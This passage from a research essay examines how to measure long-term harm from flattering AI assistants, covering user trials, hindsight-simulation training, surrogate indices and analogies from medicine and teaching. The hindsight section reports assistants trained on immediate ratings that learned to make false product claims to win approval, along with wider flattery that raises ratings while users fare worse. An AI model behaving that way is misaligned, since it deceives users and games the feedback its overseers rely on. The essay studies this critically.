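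*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these trials, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a model for five consecutive days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations, some used one with information from a survey they had filled in, and the rest used one with neither. Perceptions of the model's competence and usefulness, and how close people felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. If the researchers had tested only the version with memory, they might have attributed those changes to memory. They planned the trial to detect effects of at least *d* = 0.30, so it could easily miss effects as small as those in the three-week sycophancy study.

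Long-term use can also do some good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI intervention designed to support students' wellbeing. Students who received it did slightly better over time on resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, although all three results only narrowly reached statistical significance. The intervention's purpose may matter more than how long students used it.

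Only two of the teams varied sycophancy itself:

| Trial | Contact with the assistant | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or one conversation | Endorsing or condemning the user's actions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging answers, or no assistant |
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks, or once | Relationship-seeking, topic and memory |
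| Fang and colleagues | Daily for four weeks | Text or voice, and topic |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, follow-up after two to three weeks | Safety instructions, actionability and personal information |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Daily for five days | Source of personal information |

### How much the trials can tell a developer

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. That is true if the effects are real and last, but having more users doesn't make an uncertain estimate more certain. The average could also hide a larger fall among a few people. The researchers looked for stronger effects among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and found none. However, differences between subgroups are much harder to detect than an overall effect, so they may have missed some.

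Paying participants affects what the trials can measure. Participants in the three-week study earned about $12 an hour, plus $10 for completing every session, so they had a reason to return even if they disliked the assistant. Their attendance is therefore weak evidence of retention. In the ChatGPT study, people averaged 5.3 minutes a day when the minimum was five, which looks more like completing a task than confiding in a friend. People who use assistants heavily by choice may react more strongly. On the other hand, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where flattery was likely to do damage, so the 12 conversations in their study may have contained more risky advice than most people's conversations do.

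The researchers mostly created their assistants by giving existing models special instructions, which could exaggerate the behaviour. This is less of a concern for the live-chat experiment. Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversation histories to ordinary GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 and found that both endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic version did, so the critical version was the unusual one. But companies have released many models since, and the size of the effect on their users depends on how much those models still flatter them.

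Self-reports are a bigger problem for some outcomes than for others. Feeling less satisfied with one's friends is itself part of the outcome, but someone who says he is willing to apologise may never do it. Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test by letting people take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. People had reported feeling sadder about losing relationship-seeking models than relationship-avoiding ones, but on average they weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to them.

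None of the month-long trials shows what happened after people stopped using the assistant. Satisfaction with friends might recover within days, or people might have lost the habit of confiding in them. Cheng and colleagues told their participants at the end that they had assigned the assistant's opinion at random. This was right, but anyone who surveyed them a month later would be studying people who knew the flattery was part of an experiment.

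The trials also relied almost entirely on users' own accounts, so they could miss effects that users didn't notice. For example, a man might not notice that an assistant had made him less likely to ring his sister and apologise, but she could still report whether he had done so.

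## Ratings given after the consequences are known

Researchers could also go back to the man himself a month later, when he knows whether his sister is still angry, and ask him for a hindsight rating of the advice. But such ratings are slow to collect, and it would be hard to justify giving thousands of people bad advice to see how they feel about it afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead and showing them to the rater. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

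### Two ways to earn a good rating

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant which television to buy, and rates the assistant before the television arrives. Her rating depends on how good she expects the television to be, and much of that expectation comes from the assistant. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating either by recommending a better television or by raising her expectations of a bad one.

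To make this precise, Liang and colleagues measure the user's benefit by adding up what happens after the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ), for t from k to k + N

The conversation ends at step k, and the sum covers the N steps that follow. At each step t, the world is in state s_t (the television on her wall is sharp or blurred) and she takes action a_t (she keeps it or sends it back). The function r gives her benefit at that step, which depends on her preferences, θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less.

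Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a rater has to estimate it. There are two ways to do so:

foresight value = average of U over the states of the world that the user considers likely

hindsight value = average of U over the states of the world that a world model predicts

A *world model* is a program, in this case another language model, that predicts consequences. In an invented example, a suitable television is worth +1 to a shopper and an unsuitable one −1. After an enthusiastic conversation with the assistant, she is 90% sure that a television suits her, so its foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The world model estimates the chance at 20% from the product data, so the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the assistant makes her completely sure, the foresight value rises to 1 but the hindsight value stays at −0.6. The assistant can raise the hindsight value only by changing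 what she does, for instance by getting her to buy a different television.

Liang and colleagues also show that a longer simulation gives a better estimate. When a rater compares two assistants, the error from stopping after N steps is at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst possible benefit in one step. With a γ of 0.9 per month and an R of 1, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight (ordinary RLHF), about 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. But this limit shrinks only because the formula discounts the future. At this rate, a benefit three years away counts for about 2% of an immediate one, so harms that take that long to appear would hardly affect U, however long the simulation runs.

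### From a conversation to a training signal

In the experiments, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the judge and the world model. The procedure had five steps:

1. The simulated customer, who has one firm requirement, talks to the assistants of two shops.
2. In each shop, the customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. The world model reports whether the chosen product meets the requirement.
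4. Knowing this, the customer picks the shop whose service was more satisfactory.
5. The researchers train the assistant on many such choices.

For comparison, they trained other assistants on immediate feedback, which leaves out step 3. They call the full procedure *partial hindsight* when the customer learns only some of the facts and *oracle hindsight* when the customer learns all of them.

For step 5, the researchers tried two standard algorithms. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) uses the method described earlier, with a reward model and a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains directly on the recorded pairs of answers, without a reward model. For each pair, it raises the assistant's probability of giving the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the starting model.

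In one test case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. The assistant can see the product data, but the customer can't. The researchers score buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | True utility |
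|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| None | – | – | 0 |

(The −1 assumes that an unspecified resolution counts as unsuitable, which is how Liang and colleagues seem to treat it.)

The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest option. It also said that B could play 3D films, which was also false. The customer bought B, apparently saving $428 compared with C, and had reason to be pleased until the television arrived. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

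### Satisfaction rises and benefit falls

Liang and colleagues trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, in three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. For each setting they collected 11,000 pairs of conversations and recorded which one in each pair the customer chose, using 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. They tested the assistants on 1,200 further scenarios.

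In all three settings, customers' satisfaction rose and their true utility fell as the model was trained on immediate feedback. True utility rose when the model was trained on hindsight feedback instead. The table gives the final marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
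| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, with the assistant's own small model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. A score of 0.18 is much better but still modest. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because in some scenarios none of the three products is suitable and the best possible score is 0.

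A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked at what the assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned to say. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the data didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The paper also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These estimates suggested that the model had stopped reporting the facts faithfully, but had mostly not become confused about them.

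In the human study, 200 participants each shopped in one of ten scenarios with an assistant based on Llama-3-8B. The assistant had been trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants asked about the feature or the price, read answers the researchers had generated beforehand, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

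| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a company that relies on quick ratings. Participants could hardly tell the two assistants apart until they learned what they had bought, so an A/B test based on ratings given before then would probably have found no difference.

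But participants gave the "later" rating in the same five-minute session, and the researchers had assigned them their requirement. Nobody had bought a television or lived with one. The study therefore shows how people change their ratings when they learn a relevant fact, which is simpler than changing their minds after months of experience. It also used only ten scenarios.

The researchers also tested whether the training affected other behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B models trained only on the marketplace and ran them on general tests of honesty and privacy:

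| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on hallucination tasks (TrustLLM) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Recognizing false answers to questions (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Refusing to reveal private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Answers that change with the user's stated preference (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Liang and colleagues call this strong generalization. It is surprising that training on tasks about televisions carries over to tasks about private email addresses at all. But hindsight training improved the sycophancy score, in the last row, by less than two points.

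### Does simulation remove the incentive to mislead?

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model need not give the assistant an incentive to lie. If the world model doesn't take the conversation as input, nothing the assistant says can make the simulated television sharper. The results with the small world model support this, because true utility stayed positive even though the model's predictions were less accurate.

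The argument covers lies about what will happen after a given choice, but the assistant also influences the choice itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world model predicts a benefit of 0.8 for a brand whose real benefit is 0.2, and correctly predicts 0.5 for a rival. Training then rewards the assistant for selling the overrated brand, and for exaggerating when that persuades hesitant customers. Even with a perfect world model, training would reward a lie that led someone to a choice she was later glad of. This hardly matters with televisions, since the truth is usually enough to get a customer to the right product.

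The rater's limited view causes another problem, which Liang and colleagues illustrate with a dishwasher purchase. A customer wanted adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them for $950 and B had them for $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only A did. The customer bought A, found that the racks adjusted and, with partial hindsight, never learned that B would have saved $180. The researchers' rule scores this purchase 770 / 950 = 0.81. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further about the products, so they couldn't mark down an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase.

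The simulated customer has to behave like a real one too. Liang and colleagues checked this by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The language model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and 95% of its actions matched people's. But a model that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in eighteen attempts. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language-model judges predicted whether real users of a personalized research tool liked its output, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that estimates from simulated users of how often AI agents succeed with real American users were off by about 15 percentage points on average.

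*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and its customers, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a language model the conversation up to a certain point, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. The simulated messages were close to the real ones for customers who eventually paid. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and real customers 45%. Telling the model that it could lose interest made the simulated customers less keen overall, but they often lost interest in the wrong conversations.

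An assistant trained on such customers would rarely meet anyone who found it pushy and left. More realistic raters wouldn't necessarily help, because they may reproduce people's immediate approval more faithfully. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, trains simulated users to produce private reactions and a rating after each reply. Their ratings match real users' ratings better than a prompted model's do, but real users give such ratings before they know how things turned out. *LifeSim* (2026) simulates long sequences of events in a user's life but scores assistants on whether they meet the user's intentions, which may be unwise.

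### Advice about a marriage

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should leave her husband after a year of quarrels. To give a rater hindsight, a simulator would have to predict how her life goes over the next few years both if she leaves and if she stays.

In the shop, the world model could use a table of product features that the assistant could not change. Here, the only description of the husband is in the conversation. A simulator given the whole conversation also gets the assistant's contributions, such as a suggestion that he is manipulative, and may predict that leaving goes well. Without the conversation, it has no information about him. A developer could give it only the user's first message, written before the assistant replied, but that would still be only her account.

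People's lives are also much harder to predict than televisions. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used survey data on American families, from a child's birth to age nine, to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, such as household income and the child's health. They had more than 15,000 possible predictors and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones, the complex models typically did little better than a very simple method.

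Language models might do better because they have already learned a great deal about how lives tend to go. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model on life events written as text, partly so that researchers could explore how a life might have gone differently. But predicting what usually happens to people like this woman is easier than predicting how her life would differ if she left, because no survey can observe the same person both leaving and staying.

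The method can still be useful when its predictions are poor, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but systematic errors remain. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) asked six recent models to predict people's life satisfaction from their survey profiles, and the predictions varied much less from person to person than the real answers did. If a simulator similarly predicts that most people end up fairly content whatever they choose, the simulated futures will give the rater little reason to prefer one piece of advice to another, and the rater may go by which answer was more pleasant to read.

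Hindsight simulation could help with parts of the advice. The rent on a second flat, the waiting time for a counsellor and the legal rules on custody can be checked almost as easily as a screen's resolution, and an assistant would be rated lower for getting them wrong. A simulator could also show the rater several plausible futures, which would count against an assistant that promised she would be happier alone. But it could not settle whether a calmer but lonelier life would be better for her, and two sensible raters could disagree about the same simulated future.

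### Asking real users again

Real users have the advantage of knowing their own circumstances. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected ratings from eight participants over two weeks with a browser extension called BITE. When a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini fell into one of nine categories, such as shopping, travel or relationships, the extension prompted the participant for a rating. It prompted them again when they opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. For example, an email about a hotel booking might trigger a second rating of the travel advice.

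The extension recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings. When people changed their ratings, the answers usually came off worse:

| What people rated | Ratings that changed | Up | Down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

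A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work. The p-value was 0.068 even with 29 changes in the same direction, probably because the test compared people instead of ratings and few people were responsible for the changes. The test's standard approximation gives 0.068 when just four people all move the same way.

Only the result for trust passes the usual threshold of 0.05. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 23%, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The downward trend may also have a simpler explanation. If most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, random changes would mostly be downward.

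The study is therefore weak evidence that people generally trust answers less after using them, and better evidence that researchers can collect such ratings in everyday life. The interviews also suggest why people reconsider. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy when emailing colleagues, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a recipe, had to look for help on YouTube, and ended up with less food than expected. A third rated an answer about a school project higher after reading several papers on the subject.

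These are mostly small matters that people can check within days, and 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework. The email is also only a rough sign that something has happened, since some actions, such as following advice to stop confiding in one's mother, don't produce a confirmation message.

### What hindsight gets wrong

A later rating can also be wrong because of *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person deciding couldn't have known the result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a classic experiment with 692 people. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and extend his life but kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision to operate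 from −3 to 3.

When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.1). When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). The outcome influenced even those who said it shouldn't count (*d* = 0.64). In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, 46 people judged parents' decisions, and the outcome also swayed their ratings in all four dilemmas.

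Outcome bias makes a single hindsight rating unreliable, but it affects an average of many ratings less. Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and bad advice 50%. If one user gets good advice and another gets bad advice, only the good advice works out in 35% of such pairs, and only the bad advice in 15%. The rest are ties. Good advice therefore wins 70% of the pairs that aren't ties, so a reward model trained on many pairs would still learn to prefer it. Simulation can show a rater twenty possible outcomes of the same advice, while a real user experiences only one.

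Averaging doesn't help when one kind of mistake is easier to see than another. If the café owner opens her café and it fails, she will blame the assistant that encouraged her, but she will never know if an assistant talked her out of a café that would have thrived. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings to reduce flattery might therefore learn to discourage people too often.

A more practical difficulty is that after six months, few people could say which parts of a decision came from an assistant and which from a friend. BITE dealt with this by showing people the original question and answer with a summary of what they had done since, and participants said their browsing history helped them remember their reasoning. Such reminders have their own influence, since whoever writes the summary decides what goes into it.

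People also rationalize their decisions. Someone who has left her husband on an assistant's advice, and can't undo it, has a strong motive to believe that the advice was good. This pushes her rating up where outcome bias might push it down, and nobody can tell from the rating which effect was stronger. Rationalization may partly explain why, in the study by Sharma and colleagues, most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief remained pleased.

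The hardest problem arises when the assistant has changed the standards by which the user judges it. The formula for U takes her preferences, θ, as fixed. But if an assistant has taken her side in every quarrel for a year, she may have come to think that a good partner never contradicts her. She would then judge both her marriage and the advice to leave it by that standard, and sincerely rate the advice highly. Standards can also become stricter. One BITE participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how often the assistant affirmed her, and she decided to take its praise less seriously.

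Researchers could test whether using an assistant changes what people think good advice sounds like. They could randomly give people a flattering or a franker assistant for several months, then ask everyone to rate the same answers to other people's questions. If people given the flattering assistant rated flattering answers higher than the others did, the most likely reason would be that their assistant had changed their idea of good advice.

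## Predicting later outcomes from early measurements

An experiment like that would take months, and the company might have replaced both assistants by the time it finished. Medical researchers have the same problem. In a cancer trial, they may measure whether tumours shrink because they don't yet know whether the patients will live longer. Tumour size is then a surrogate for survival. For the café owner's decision, a surrogate might be whether she counted the passers-by within a week of reading the assistant's answer.

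### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single number, the outcome they predict. The method needs past data on people whose later outcome is already known, and a new experiment that has only early measurements. For an assistant, it would work like this:

1. Take past users and learn how their early measurements, such as first-week ratings, predict how they were doing six months later.
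2. Randomly give new users the old or the new version, and take the same early measurements.
3. Apply the rule from step 1 to predict each new user's outcome.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the old version from the average for the new one.

In symbols, S stands for a user's early measurements, Y for the later outcome and X for what the company knew about the user beforehand. The surrogate index is

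μ(s, x) = average of Y among past users with S = s and X = x

predicted effect = average μ with the new version − average μ with the old version

If the rule is linear, the predicted effect is the sum of the changes in the early measurements, each multiplied by its weight in the past data.

The prediction is right under three conditions. Here W is the version a user gets, and P shows whether the user belongs to the new experiment (E) or the past data. Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes the user would have with the old and the new version, and S(0) and S(1) are the corresponding values of S. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

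| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X and P = E | Which version people get is unrelated to how they would have fared with either. Random assignment ensures this. |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S, X and P = E | Among similar people with the same early measurements, those with the new version do as well later as those with the old one. |
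| Comparability | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | Similar people with the same early measurements do as well later in the new experiment as they did in the past data. |

Surrogacy, the most demanding condition, requires that the change affect the later outcome only through the measured surrogates. Comparability also requires some overlap between the early measurements of past and new users, because data on mildly pleased users can't be used to predict what happens to delighted ones.

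Athey and colleagues prove that these conditions can't be tested with the data used for the prediction, so someone has to wait for the later outcome at least once. They had that outcome for a Californian job-training programme from the late 1980s, which randomly assigned welfare recipients and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. They set this result aside, learned the prediction rule from 13,725 people in three other places, and applied it to the first six quarters of data from Riverside.

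The index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming the effect in the first six quarters continued unchanged would have given 11.7, which is too high because the programme's benefit faded. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1.

This impressive match may be partly luck. When the researchers tested their assumptions on the data they had set aside, surrogacy passed at six quarters but comparability failed. People in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record. The result also depends heavily on surrogacy. Without that assumption, the same six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain.

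### Approval that rises for a different reason

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the following formula gives users' later outcome:

later outcome = 0.5 × approval − 0.3 × flattery

All of a company's past updates changed approval by changing the accuracy of answers, without changing flattery. In its data, each extra point of approval therefore goes with an extra 0.5 points of later outcome, and the company adopts approval as its only surrogate. The next update raises approval by 0.2 points, but it does so by adding one unit of flattery.

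predicted effect = 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10

actual effect = 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.20

The company randomized properly and read its past data correctly. Surrogacy is what broke, because flattery affects the outcome by a route that approval doesn't capture. Among users who approve equally, those with the new version end up 0.3 points worse off. (Strictly speaking, comparability fails too, since the new experiment now includes people for whom the old link between approval and outcome doesn't hold. But both failures come from the same missing measurement.)

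The company could fix this by measuring flattery as well. An index that combined approval and flattery with the right weights would predict −0.20. But the company can't estimate the −0.3 weight on flattery from its past updates, because none of them changed flattery, so it needs a long experiment with an update that does. If it gave the flattering update to a small group for six months and the outcome fell by 0.20, it could subtract the 0.10 gain expected from approval and attribute the remaining −0.30 to the one-unit increase in flattery.

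*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. It states as a general rule that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. In practice, noise would raise the number well above this minimum.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example. Clicks on informative advertisements are correlated with purchases, so a company that judged a clickbait advertisement by its clicks would overestimate the sales it produces. Also measuring time spent on the shop's website would probably reduce the error.

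The weights can also be wrong from the start if something unmeasured influences both the early measurement and the later outcome. Someone with plenty of free time may use a service a lot this week and also next year, without this week's use causing next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can make the prediction wrong even when the change affects the later outcome only through the early measurements. The same problem arises in evaluating an assistant if cheerful people both rate its answers highly and do well later. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which methods that relied on such non-experimental comparisons often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

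### A drug that fixed the heartbeat

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a much more serious example of a failed surrogate. Heart-attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable that they might save lives.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried one or more of three drugs on 2,309 patients with few or no symptoms. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the trial randomly assigned only these patients to continue on the drug or take a placebo. Treatment had therefore already worked, as measured by the surrogate, for everyone in the comparison.

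After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have made no difference, so the drugs must have done harm in some way that counting the beats didn't capture. A larger study of how well the drugs suppressed extra beats would only have made doctors more confident in them. In the invented example, flattery also did harm that the early measurement didn't capture.

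A surrogate's failure in one group doesn't automatically carry over to others either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. Whether a surrogate works in one group of patients, or for one kind of assistant, is only limited evidence of whether it will work in another.

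### Popular teachers

Teaching is a closer example to AI assistants because the people who give the ratings are also the people who are supposed to benefit. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigned students to professors in its core courses, so good students couldn't seek out good teachers. Everyone teaching a course used the same syllabus and exams. Students also had to take the follow-on courses, so those who had a bad introduction to calculus still appeared in the later results.

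Carrell and West estimated how much each professor raised students' scores in the professor's own course and in the more advanced courses that followed. Professors who did well by the scores in their own course tended to do badly by the scores in later ones. Student evaluations went up with scores in the current course and down with scores in later courses. The calculus professor whose students did worst later on ranked sixth in the evaluations.

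The exam scores are as worrying as the evaluations, because an exam is an objective measurement and higher scores still predicted worse later results. Professors saw the exam in advance, so they could spend class time raising that term's scores at the expense of lasting knowledge. A company could make the same mistake if it replaced thumbs-up clicks with an immediate check of whether the assistant had solved the problem. An assistant that solved all of a student's homework problems would pass that check every week, but the student might still fail the exam.

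The results for both exam scores and evaluations come from introductory calculus at a single academy, so they may not hold for other subjects. The link with evaluations is also only a correlation across professors, so it doesn't show that being liked makes anyone teach worse. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2008, Carrell and West made the milder claim that evaluations across all subjects were "poor predictors" of later achievement. Poor predictors would be useless for deciding whom to promote, but if higher evaluations went with lower later achievement, a college that relied on them would promote the wrong people.

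### Predictions that held up at Netflix and Google

Reversals make good stories, so they probably get more attention than they deserve. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction. Some of the best evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, took 200 past tests of the company's personalization algorithms, which covered 1,098 new versions. The later outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. They predicted it from the first 14 days of the same measure:

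predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁ × (day 1) + β₂ × (day 2) + … + β₁₄ × (day 14)

They then checked whether the prediction and the full measurement led to the same conclusion about each version (better, worse or no clear difference). The conclusions matched about 95% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the full measurement found no clear difference for about 79% of versions, so always guessing "no clear difference" would have matched about 79% of the time.

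The figures for successful versions are more informative. Of the versions that a team using the index would have launched, 79% also turned out clearly better after 63 days. The team would have launched 65% of all the versions that turned out clearly better, and none that turned out clearly worse. Missing a third of the good versions is tolerable if each test takes two weeks instead of nine, because the team can run more tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53% more tests would make up for the missed versions.

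The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, which made the task easier. The study also could not count any harm that appeared in the third month. Netflix has nevertheless taken the approach further. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to justify a new early measurement, which it had since computed for 257 tests.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index available after the first month to predict the effect on 18-month revenue, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the predicted effect from the actual one. But choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

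Google's studies of how experience changes people's willingness to click on advertisements also made predictions possible. Each day, Hohnhold and colleagues compared people who had seen the new advertisements for weeks with a new group seeing them for the first time. For ten changes to the advertisements, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level quickly at first and then more slowly, following roughly the same kind of curve with a common learning rate.

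A known curve lets an evaluator extrapolate. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If it follows a curve like Google's, the share visible after seven days is

1 − 2^(−7/30) = 0.15

A company could then multiply the seven-day effect by about 6.7 to estimate the final effect. But this would multiply the noise by the same factor, and it assumes that the effect stays in the same direction.

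Hohnhold and colleagues also built models that predicted the learned response from the quality of the advertisements. The models worked for a fairly large class of changes, but changes to the user interface were much harder to predict. Each data point took a three-month study, so even Google had very few. The long-term studies still influenced decisions, including a 2011 change to the formula that decides which advertisements people see.

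These long-run outcomes are all commercial: use of a streaming service, revenue, and willingness to click on advertisements. An AI company could use the same methods to predict six-month retention very accurately, but users can come back more often while benefiting less. The job training example is more encouraging because its outcome was whether people had work.

### Which early signals might serve for assistants

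The exceptions the workshop identified matter more for flattery than the general rule does. Reversals are more common with some kinds of change, including changes to content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a randomly chosen group of users, and the biggest effects came from removing the controls on clickbait and low-quality advertising sites. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more content. After two years, they were less active overall than other users. YouTube did the reverse by ranking "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

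Flattery seems more like clickbait than like most changes that websites test. The usual finding that early effects are in the same direction as later ones may therefore be least reliable for the updates that matter most here, those that make an assistant more flattering.

A useful early signal would be one that flattery moves in the opposite direction from approval. Several of the measurements from the trials described earlier might do this:

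| Early signal | Later outcome it might predict | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weak plans that the assistant praises in a fixed test | Money and time lost on bad decisions | The assistant may flatter in ways the test doesn't cover |
| Whether users check advice with a person or against the facts | Quality of decisions | People may check more because the answers are poor |
| Willingness to apologise after a quarrel | State of the relationship | Intentions may come to nothing, and sometimes no apology is due |
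| Preference for friends over the assistant as a source of advice | Satisfaction with social life | The assistant may simply have given good advice |
| A second rating two days later | Regret after months | Users may not have discovered the problem yet |

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), on systems that recommend posts and videos, suggests asking users directly for their preferences, using surveys, and relying on signals that take deliberation or effort to give. These are sensible candidates, but people can still favour flattery after thinking it over, as they did with agreeable political tweets.

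To validate one of these signals, a company would need to show, across several versions of an assistant, that the effect on the signal predicts the effect on users months later. None of the assistant trials described earlier did this. Meta's link between hearts and retention is only a correlation across users. As late as August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues mentioned chatbots only as a case where a similar problem may exist, and drew their evidence from services such as search, social media, streaming and travel booking. Judging by the published trials discussed here, these signals are still educated guesses, though a company may have tested them privately.

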